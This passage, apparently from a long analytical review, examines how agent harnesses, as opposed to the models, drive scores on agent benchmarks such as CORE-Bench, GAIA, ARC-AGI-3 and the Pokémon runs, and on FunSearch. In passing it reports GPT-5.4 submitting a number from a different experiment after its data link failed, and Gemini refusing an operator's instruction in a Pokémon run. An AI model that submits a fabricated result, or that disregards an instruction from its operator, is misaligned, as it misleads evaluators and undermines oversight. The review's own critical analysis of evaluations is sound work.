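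Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction columns and conclude that the harness accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that quarter is probably noise, because an interaction estimated from only three rounds includes some run-to-run variation. In a five-by-five grid with three rounds, chance alone would give the interaction about a third as much variation as the repeated runs (16 independent comparisons against 50). For the clinical data tasks, chance would account for 12.7 of the interaction's 14.1 points, which leaves hardly any evidence of a real interaction. Subtracting the expected noise from both columns lowers the harness's average share from about 24% to about 17%.

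No harness was best for every combination of model and kind of task. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. With all five models, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task, but with only the three models in the main comparison, the harness mattered more for patient histories. Wang and colleagues also cite *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which compared three frontier models in three configurations of one harness on part of SWE-bench. There, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

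### Two harnesses that hardly differ

A study of scientific agents seems to contradict these results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used the Corral framework to run three models in two harnesses across eight scientific domains, more than 25,000 times in total. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variation to the model and 1.5% to the harness.

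More exactly, the 41.4% is the share attributed to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated by giving each model separate test questions for each domain. They used that estimate, along with the harness, the environment and other factors, to predict how often agents would succeed. The percentages are shares of the variation this prediction explains, whereas the shares in *MedicalHarness* also count the variation between repeated runs. The models also differed widely in ability, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

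The two harnesses, however, were nearly the same. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text. In the other, the model's interface returns the tool calls in a structured form. Both harnesses then run the tool, add the result to the history and repeat. Ríos-García and colleagues treated the tools as part of the environment and kept them fixed, while Wang and colleagues count how tools reach the model as part of the harness.

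The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that tool-call format mattered little on these tasks. It is weak evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that better harnesses alone can't fix how agents reason, because the main comparison included no harness designed to do that.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If a harness mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its effect should shrink as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered this prediction, which means publishing it before collecting the data. The study, by a single independent researcher, used 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions that involve searching the web and reading files. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses:

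- ReAct, which alternates between thinking and acting.
- A harness that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.
- A harness in which the model writes a complete plan first and then carries it out.

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points, excluding runs that crashed because of a software fault.

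| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the prediction holds for the three Claude models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. It fails on the harder ones, where Opus has the largest gap of all. Starace concludes that the effect of the harness isn't guaranteed to shrink as models improve. (The best of three scores is always above the worst, even if only chance separates them, so the gaps of 3 to 6 points mean little.)

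Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, but this 28-point gap is less reliable than it looks. The software fault affected Opus most in the two harnesses with a plan, and counting the crashed runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. Some or all of the gap could also come from the tools, since ReAct used a web browser while the other two harnesses used a search tool and a text editor.

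The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. On the easier ones, Haiku scored 22.6% when it planned first, clearly worse than in either of the other harnesses. So the way a harness organises the work can matter even when the tools are the same, and planning first can lower a weaker model's score.

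Different teams' scores on SWE-bench Verified varied widely for older models but can lie close together for the newest ones. The harness's effect may have shrunk less than this suggests, because some of the earlier variation may come from comparing different models. Starace cites a gap from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little effort to get the best out of it and 62.2% with a lot. But Anthropic released two models under that name in 2024, and reported scores of 33.4% for the first and 49.0% for the second. If the 33% comes from the first model and the 62.2% from the second, about half of the gap is due to the difference between the models.

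Mixing model versions can also hide the effect of the harness. If one range of scores covers both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the older model in a good harness may score close to the newer one in a poor harness. High scores also leave less room for harnesses to make a difference, especially on a benchmark where at least 16% of the tasks are faulty. A fair test would run each exact version in the same set of harnesses, as Starace did.

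METR measures time horizons mostly with two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before one action goes ahead. Readers had asked whether models would do much better in the products that their developers had tuned for them, and METR tested this in February 2026.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5's performance in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5's in Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the developer's harness would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The difference between harnesses was not statistically significant for either model.

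The developers' harnesses had some disadvantages. METR's connections to them were still rough, and it had matched each model with the general harness that seemed to suit it better. Claude Code and Codex are also designed mainly for working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was present to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, reached a poor solution and submitted it without trying another approach. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

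All four of METR's harnesses were usable, so its result is consistent with the large gaps between harnesses in other experiments. It suggests that a well-tuned product adds little to a sound general harness on these tasks, but it can't show how much worse a model would perform in a bad one.

### Choosing the best harness after the fact

The largest gap in these studies comes from CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran three models in three harnesses each on a corrected set of 39 tasks:

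| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 would lead by almost 49 points on a benchmark that used only CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 would lead slightly on one that used only OpenCode. The models' reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores in those two harnesses still differed by 44 points. This reversal is a good reason to be cautious about any ranking from a single harness, including the one in *AUTOLAB*, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.36.

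Opus 4.5 had the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded in only one of the two harnesses. Nadgir and colleagues also calculated that both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would score 100% if someone always picked the right harness for each task. They conclude that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve.

That figure is an oracle selection, so it counts lucky successes along with real ones. If the harness made no difference and Opus 4.5 had an 82% chance of solving any task, two runs would disagree on about 39 × 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 tasks, or between 11 and 12, which is what happened. If the three harnesses had independent chances of 82%, 82% and 90% on every task, the probability that all three would fail on at least one of the 39 tasks would be only about 12%. A combined score of 100% is therefore close to what luck alone would produce.

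Real tasks aren't equally hard, so chance would cause fewer disagreements than this. The failures also had different causes in the two harnesses. Across the three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from calculating the wrong quantity, which never happened in OpenCode. In OpenCode, 14 of 20 failures came from missing software or running out of time on repeated repairs. These patterns are decent evidence that the harnesses changed what the models could do, but the 100% doesn't show by how much.

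Counting every task that a model solves in at least one harness becomes more misleading as the number of harnesses grows. If a model solves a task 30% of the time in each of five harnesses, the task has an 83% chance of being counted as solvable. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini in nine harnesses on the same issues from SWE-bench Verified, among other tasks, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary from run to run. A list of every issue solved in at least one of the nine harnesses would have given the model nine chances at each issue. The best single harness would solve fewer issues than the list contained, even if all nine were equally good.

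Repeated runs can correct for this. An evaluator could run every harness ten times on every task, use the first five runs to choose the best harness for each task, and score that choice on the other five. Lucky successes in the first five runs would mostly not recur in the other five. A simpler check would compare one run in each of three harnesses with three runs in a single harness, so both sides get three attempts. Nadgir and colleagues ran five models five more times each, but all in Codex, so those runs can't separate luck from the choice of harness.

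### What the harnesses supplied

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results. Any of these can include task-specific structure, but most of the features researchers tested individually had none.

To isolate such features, Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism without changing the others. They also limited how much text the model could take in, because the ordinary harnesses rarely filled the models' full capacity. Under that limit, removing the summaries of earlier work lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score on the web portals from 0.44 to 0.05. The history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs, so most runs stopped early.

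The other mechanisms had less consistent effects. Without a tool for writing and updating its own plan, GPT-OSS-120B took far fewer steps on the web portals and its score fell by 0.18, while Qwen's score there didn't change. Hiding the tools behind a search function often led the models to call a tool incorrectly after finding it. On the clinical calculations, Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score.

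Some of the score differences between the ready-made harnesses came from whether the agent submitted an answer. For the clinical calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared each model's scores on only the questions it had answered in every harness. In eight of the ten comparisons, scores in the best and worst harnesses then differed by at most 0.06, while the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by as much as 0.54.

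Features that encode something about the task appear mainly in *ReCreate*. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read records of GPT-5 mini's attempts and improve its harness. Useful changes in their examples included a rule for data science tasks to test every statistical model on data held back from training, and a rule for coding tasks to check that the agent's changes would show up in the submission. The coding check, which encodes how the benchmark collects answers rather than how to repair software, could alone improve the pass rate by more than 2%.

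The main features sort as follows:

| Feature | Study | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of earlier work | *MedicalHarness* | General-purpose |
| An empty plan that the model fills in | *MedicalHarness* | General-purpose |
| Tools that the model can call directly | *MedicalHarness* | General-purpose |
| Planner, actor and rater roles | GAIA comparison | General-purpose |
| To-do lists and helper agents | METR's comparison | General-purpose |
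| A rule about testing statistical models | *ReCreate* | Task-specific |
| A check on how the benchmark collects changes | *ReCreate* | Task-specific |
| Steps copied from an earlier successful run | Corral | Task-specific |

The last row comes from a separate experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues, who started agents partway through earlier runs of the same task. On routine work, such as training a model to predict the properties of materials, giving agents the first one or two steps of a successful run raised success rates. On problems such as identifying an unknown molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. By then there was little left to work out, so the improvement reflects the help more than the agents' own ability.

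### Why a harness effect doesn't measure human insight

A harness effect is not by itself a measure of human insight. It measures how much a model's score changes when the software around it changes, and that can happen without anyone having worked out part of the problem. A summary of earlier work keeps a long run going whatever the task is. (A harness can also help by retaining a model's reasoning between steps, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 will show.)

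A gap between harnesses can also come from a fault in the worse one. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that the links to its data led to a folder that didn't exist. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In the other two harnesses, GPT-5.4 reached the paper's code, fixed a crash by changing one setting and got the right answer, though their designers hadn't supplied any insight into the paper. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in CORE-Agent and repaired the links itself.

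When a harness contains advice about the task, a model may have written that advice. On average over 13 sets of tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 66.2% in harnesses written by Claude Opus 4.5 and 60.1% in the best of three designed by people. This doesn't show that Opus designs better harnesses than a specialist would, because the three human designs were general prompting methods, such as asking the model to criticise and revise its answer, while Opus had seen graded attempts at about 20 tasks of each kind. People supplied the practice tasks, the grading and the procedure for making changes, and Opus found many of the rules. When GPT-5 mini revised the harness in place of Opus, the results failed to beat the human designs in most domains.

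People may have put structure in the task, where every harness receives it, so a small harness effect doesn't show that they supplied little. Corral includes several versions of each task with different amounts of guidance. In the most guided version of its microscope experiment, the instructions specify every scanning setting. In the least guided, the agent receives only the objective and has to choose where to scan and work out a mathematical relationship from the measurements. The effect of this guidance is counted under differences between environments and their versions, which account for 30.1% of the explained variation, rather than under the harness's 1.5%. The 30.1% also reflects how hard the problems are.

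## ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon under different harnesses

Even the least guided tasks in Corral gave the agent its objective, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 do not. ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, and by September a single model's score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the model's reasoning setting. The Pokémon runs are less controlled, but they go back further and give a better idea of which kinds of help models stopped needing.

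### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit an action. In problem-space terms, the designers show the current state and name the moves, but the player has to discover what the moves do and what counts as winning.

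The designers still help in less obvious ways. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanic, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The games also avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline (roughly the median number of actions among testers who finished it) by the number of actions the AI took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%.

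Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as people, gets 25% on each and (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15 = 10% for the game. Matching people on those three levels would have earned it 40%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, and a level finished just inside that limit earns 4%. A low score can therefore mean the agent finished few levels or finished many but took many more actions than people.

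ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one, but OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a private set.

### Harnesses built around three public games

ARC Prize wants the score to reflect developer-aware generalization, so it tries to keep its own and other people's ideas about the games out of the harness. At release, it tested every model on the official leaderboard with the same short prompt and no tools. Researchers could report results from more elaborate harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify those results.

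ARC Prize became convinced that this policy was right after an early test. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids well enough, and that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen.

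The harness's failure on BP35 supports that second conclusion, but its success on TR87 counts against it, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with. ARC Prize credits the success to "the right handcrafted strategy", yet the main feature its paper describes, which let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, is general-purpose. Two games are too few to show how often such help transfers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the code tool from that of any advice in the prompts.

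### Keeping the model's reasoning between moves

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 replays to find the causes of low scores. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often identified what an action did but didn't work out how the game worked. In one game, Opus had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply.

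Researchers at OpenAI read that analysis and examined their own model's attempts. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they report two problems with the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters.

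OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Both settings are general-purpose support, because they preserve only what the model has seen and worked out. The 25-point gain is therefore good evidence that the official harness understated the model's ability, and no evidence that people had supplied a strategy. It also suggests another reading of the replays, in which an agent that makes a discovery at step 6 and loses its reasoning by step 7 looks like one that can't build theories. Lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Sol scored below OpenAI's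 estimate for the average person even when its reasoning was preserved.

OpenAI tested its own product on public games and did not report a separate score for each setting. Its post also includes no reruns of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, the two models in ARC Prize's replays.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize soon ran a similar comparison itself, on the 55 games of its Semi-Private set, which it shows to model providers only during testing. The Standard harness is the minimal one, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also uses the context features that a model's developer has designed for it, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the scores at each reasoning setting:

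| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 at low effort. The gain is probably smaller at maximum effort because a model that reasons more before each move can work the game out again from its notes after the harness discards its earlier reasoning. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, but the scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for one.

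The bottom row looks odd because, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of its thinking in private, where it is lost. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation. Its policy is to run each configuration once, so part of the difference could be luck.

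The adapter performed better than the Standard harness and cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW complains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. But TNW's headline is only partly fair, because Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two scores remain when the harness stays the same.

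A full two-by-two comparison would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used instead, because it comes from the public set and it's unclear which set is harder. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current *Official Testing Policy*.

### The notation and programs that Astra wrote

The harness gave so little help that Astra had to find its own way of describing each game. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms that Astra had named after their colours. Another lists which cell to click for each operation.

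This is a fairly pure case of restructuring. The harness presented 4,096 coloured cells, and Astra replaced them with a few objects, their lengths and the operations that change them. Amarel made the same kind of change by hand when he reduced the missionaries and cannibals problem to a few counts. Astra worked out its operators by playing, whereas GPS's users had to list them before the program could start.

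ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by the Duke researchers that lets a model run code and keep files. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote its own programs in the environment the researchers provided. The first found routes, the second handled the combat rules, the third handled moving patrols, and a fourth checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns that its human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, so these results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

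Developers may also have helped Astra outside the harness, by training it on many games of this general kind, and ARC Prize has reason to worry about that. In an earlier test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, although its prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) speculate that recent models do well on short games because developers now train them in a vast range of practice environments. If so, Astra had already practised working out unfamiliar games, even though the private games were new to it.

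### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable across companies because it gives every model the same information through the same interface. It also thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. A fixed, minimal harness also leaves little room for people to add advice. This matters a great deal for dividing credit between designers and models, because a harness builder who has watched a few games can easily write a prompt that tells the model what to look for.

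A minimal harness can still favour some models over others. OpenAI's models are trained to solve long tasks with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes this reasoning tests them under conditions that never occur in normal use. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize's human testers, unlike models in such a harness, could remember their earlier reasoning.

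OpenAI's argument is convincing for anyone who wants to know what its products can do. It is weaker for comparing companies, since each would bring its own memory system, and outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the system preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is better than publishing only one because the difference between them is informative.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished every level using the "minimal harness" from Strands, a toolkit for building agents. It compares the 99.95% score with the model's 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The harness, which builds on PRO-LONG, turns each grid into text, saves a log of the game, and lets the model search the log and run scripts. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts while playing.

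The Strands score and the official score are only loosely comparable. Strands ran 25 games, the same number as in the public set, while the official score comes from the Semi-Private set. Strands also measured its own score. It published the code that loads the system prompt but not the prompt itself, so readers can't tell from the post whether the prompt included advice about the games. The public games had been online for months, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

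None of this means that the agent cheated. The 734 scripts suggest that Opus 5 did most of the modelling of each game, and the tools that Strands describes are general-purpose. But testing the claim that the harness added 70 points requires comparing both harnesses on the same games. Strands could do this by running its harness and the Standard one on the public set and publishing the system prompt.

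According to Strands, NVIDIA's harness reached 100% with the same model. NVIDIA says it chose to have the agent interact directly with the games rather than build a program that models them. If two such different designs both reach nearly perfect scores, the particular design probably matters less than giving the model some way to keep what it has learned.

### Memory, tools and knowing the rules

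DiG-bench helps distinguish failures of memory from failures of strategy. In its 70 games, players must again discover the rules and the goal, but each screen is a short line of text. The basic harness preserves the model's reasoning and, in most runs, the whole history, so models rarely fail because of memory.

When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on tactics, the number of games it beat rose from 18 to 69 out of 70. Once it knew the rules, the model could nearly always plan and carry out a solution, so its earlier failures came mostly from not knowing them.

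Richer harnesses didn't make up for that. On the 20 hardest games, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better with file and code tools than in the basic harness. Opus 5 gained nothing from Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Most combinations had only one run per game, so small gains could have been missed. Still, the result suggests that much of what elaborate harnesses added on ARC-AGI-3 was memory, which the basic harness here already included.

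The grid format may also account for part of the difficulty. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as lines of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five. It took 29 steps per level on average, while people took 47. The same model had scored only 0.40% on the Semi-Private games at release. This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's view, based mainly on TR87, that reading the grids isn't a limiting factor. However, the rewritten games aren't exact isomorphs, because some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that a line of text can't reproduce. The harnesses also differed, so the change in representation can't explain all of the improvement.

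### What the Pokémon harnesses of 2025 supplied

ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret, but Pokémon Red and Blue are among the best-documented games. The player explores towns and caves, fights battles, and solves puzzles such as pushing boulders onto switches. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Red. A software engineer known as Joel Z, unaffiliated with Google, built a similar stream of Gemini playing Blue, which is nearly identical to Red.

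Both models had trouble reading the screen and finding their way, and the two harnesses helped them in different ways. Claude saw a screenshot with coordinates and coloured squares marking where it could walk, and a tool could move it to any reachable point on the screen. Gemini received more detailed labels and a text map. It could also call on a second copy of itself to plan routes across areas it had already explored. Joel Z had told that copy exactly which search algorithm to follow, so a trip that might take Claude a day of wandering could take Gemini a turn or two. Another helper had instructions for boulder puzzles.

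Joel Z also changed the harness during the run. He added the route planner while Gemini was stuck in a maze, and Gemini then got through. Another time, he told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but it refused and left the floor. He was open about these changes and said that the run didn't show Gemini to be the better player. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in May 2025, after 406 hours, and the result reflects both the model's ability and the help Joel Z gave after seeing where it failed.

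A small experiment from that spring supports his caution. The anonymous *Research Notes* (2025) ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red in nearly the same harness and wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. All three models needed the coloured squares to navigate competently. They also needed a label, read from the game's memory, giving their current location. Without it, they made up a location and acted on it.

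Brief strategic advice could also help. When the writer advised Claude to explore mazes by "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up to try the next, Claude searched a forest systematically for a while but gave up just short of the exit. This advice gave Claude a method for solving a kind of problem, whereas the location label supplied a fact about the screen. The notes describe a handful of runs with frequent changes, so they are better evidence of which kinds of help mattered than of how much each mattered.

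### One harness for five models

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, set out to make such runs comparable. They point out that the well-known runs used different games and harnesses, and measured progress in different units, with actions for Claude, hours for Gemini and steps for GPT-5. Nobody could say how much of each result came from the model. Their framework describes every system by its input, tools, memory and feedback, and by whether it was trained for the game.

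The task is to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym, a boss battle near the start. A top speedrunner needs 18 minutes and an average player about 1 hour 22 minutes. Karten and colleagues ran five models in one harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached the gym, but its runs took from under 6½ to almost 21 hours.

These differences reflect the models more than those in any earlier comparison did, because all five models used the same harness. The harness also gave them a lot of help, including a route-finding algorithm and separate helpers for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives, and much of this structure is task-specific. A fast time shows that a model can use these tools well, but not whether it could manage without them. In the team's 2025 competition, no model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated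 harness. Runs with general coding harnesses such as Claude Code also had trouble staying coherent over thousands of decisions.

### Finishing the game with less help

That finding dated quickly. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) reports that Gemini finished Blue again in about March 2026 with much weaker support, and that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Red in May. Its account, with comments from people who followed the streams, makes it possible to trace what happened to each kind of help:

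| Help that people had supplied | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Text map for Gemini | Removed |
| Gemini's route planner, with its algorithm | Removed; Gemini wrote its own Python scripts |
| Gemini's helper for boulder puzzles | Removed |
| Data on where the player can walk | Removed for Gemini; still marked on Claude's screen |
| A second copy of Claude that criticised its play | Removed |
| Hints to Claude about reading the screen | Removed |
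| Notes that the model keeps for itself | Kept |

In 2025, a person chose the search algorithm for Gemini's route-finding scripts. By 2026, route-finding was still necessary, but Gemini could write the code itself.

The evidence on Claude is harder to interpret because Hershey added tools as well as removing them. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave, Victory Road, in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it didn't recognise the switches that the boulders had to land on. For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots. The new model could see the switches without zooming, so the zoom tool probably doesn't explain how it got through the cave. It could also press more buttons in a single turn, which makes its step count hard to compare with those of earlier models, and it had thrown away an item that earlier models kept using to leave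 caves before finishing a puzzle. Nobody has run Opus 4.6 in the newer harness to test whether the model or the harness made the difference.

People who watched the streams disagree about what held Opus 4.6 back. The main account attributes its difficulty to poor vision. A commenter replies that the model often saw the switch, and even considered whether it was one, but dismissed it as floor decoration. If the commenter is right, the model failed to notice that one feature of the scene mattered, which is the ability Dreyfus thought programs lacked. Hershey had told Engadget in April 2025 that a small gain in skill might be enough for Claude to finish the game, and that the benchmark would then be much less interesting.

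Training also helped the models throughout. Both quoted facts from published walkthroughs, and the first Gemini run got well past an early Claude partly because Gemini remembered that the way out of one city was behind a tree the player can cut down. The models seem to have remembered little about individual puzzles, so the runs still tested some problem solving. But Pokémon can't show how a model would handle a large game that nobody has written about.

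By the summer, harnesses provided even less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that gave it only what was on the screen, and Strands cites a similar claim by Anthropic for Claude Fable 5. Both companies were reporting on their own models, though OpenAI's run was streamed publicly. Together with the Gemini run, these reports are good evidence that maps, route planners and puzzle helpers are no longer necessary for finishing these games.

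Finishing is no longer a demanding test. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames a model takes to win its first badge in Pokémon Blue. The three models that won it were Opus 5 (160,021 frames), GPT-5.6 Sol (283,474) and Grok 4.6 (477,140), while the human record is about 40,435. Kimi K3 stalled near the start. Specialised help might still save a lot of time, even for models that can finish without it.

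A model can now create that help itself. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts Pokémon Red and Emerald with no hand-made tools. As it plays, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, and revises its own prompt. In the early and middle parts of both games, the system was about as efficient as a harness people had built for the games. People still designed the procedure the model uses to improve its harness, but the knowledge of how to play Pokémon came from the model's training and its own attempts.

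## Human and machine contributions in AI mathematics

Games have built-in rules for determining a win, but in research mathematics someone has to decide what would count as an answer and how to check it. Language models had their early successes on problems where a short program, written by people, can check the answers.

### How FunSearch built a cap set

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, works much as Eurisko did with its fleets. It alters candidates, tests them and keeps those that score well. The candidates are small pieces of code, and a language model alters them.

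*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied program search to the cap set problem. The eight-digit case uses all 6,561 strings of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three distinct strings form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. The aim is to find the largest cap set, which is a collection of strings that contains no line.

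1. People wrote an evaluator, which scores a cap set by its size.
2. They also wrote a skeleton. It gives every string a priority, then keeps adding the string with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line.
3. The function that sets the priorities starts out giving every string the same number.
4. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring good ones, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The language model writes the next version.
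5. The skeleton runs the new version. FunSearch stores it with its score, or discards it if it failed, and returns to step 4. A run takes about a million samples from the model.

The best function produced a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it.

The skeleton builds part of the solution even when the model contributes nothing. If all priorities are equal and ties go to the lowest string in numerical order, it collects exactly the 2^8, or 256, strings made of 0s and 1s, which is half the record. This is a simple weak-solver control, but it doesn't mean that the skeleton did half the work, because the last few strings are much harder to add than the first few.

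The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a better test on a related object called an "admissible set", which describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch built a complete set of 3,003 vectors in two of five runs with the skeleton and in none of five without it. When random edits replaced the language model, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set, even after 50 million programs.

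Researchers read FunSearch's winning program for a smaller admissible set and noticed that it treated certain groups of three coordinates alike. Fewer than 1% of complete sets of that size have this symmetry. The researchers limited later searches to sets that had it, and without that restriction FunSearch couldn't complete the set of 3,003. Credit for the larger set is therefore shared, much as it was when researchers read a solver's chessboard proofs and built the pattern they saw into a new program.

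### AlphaEvolve and expert advice

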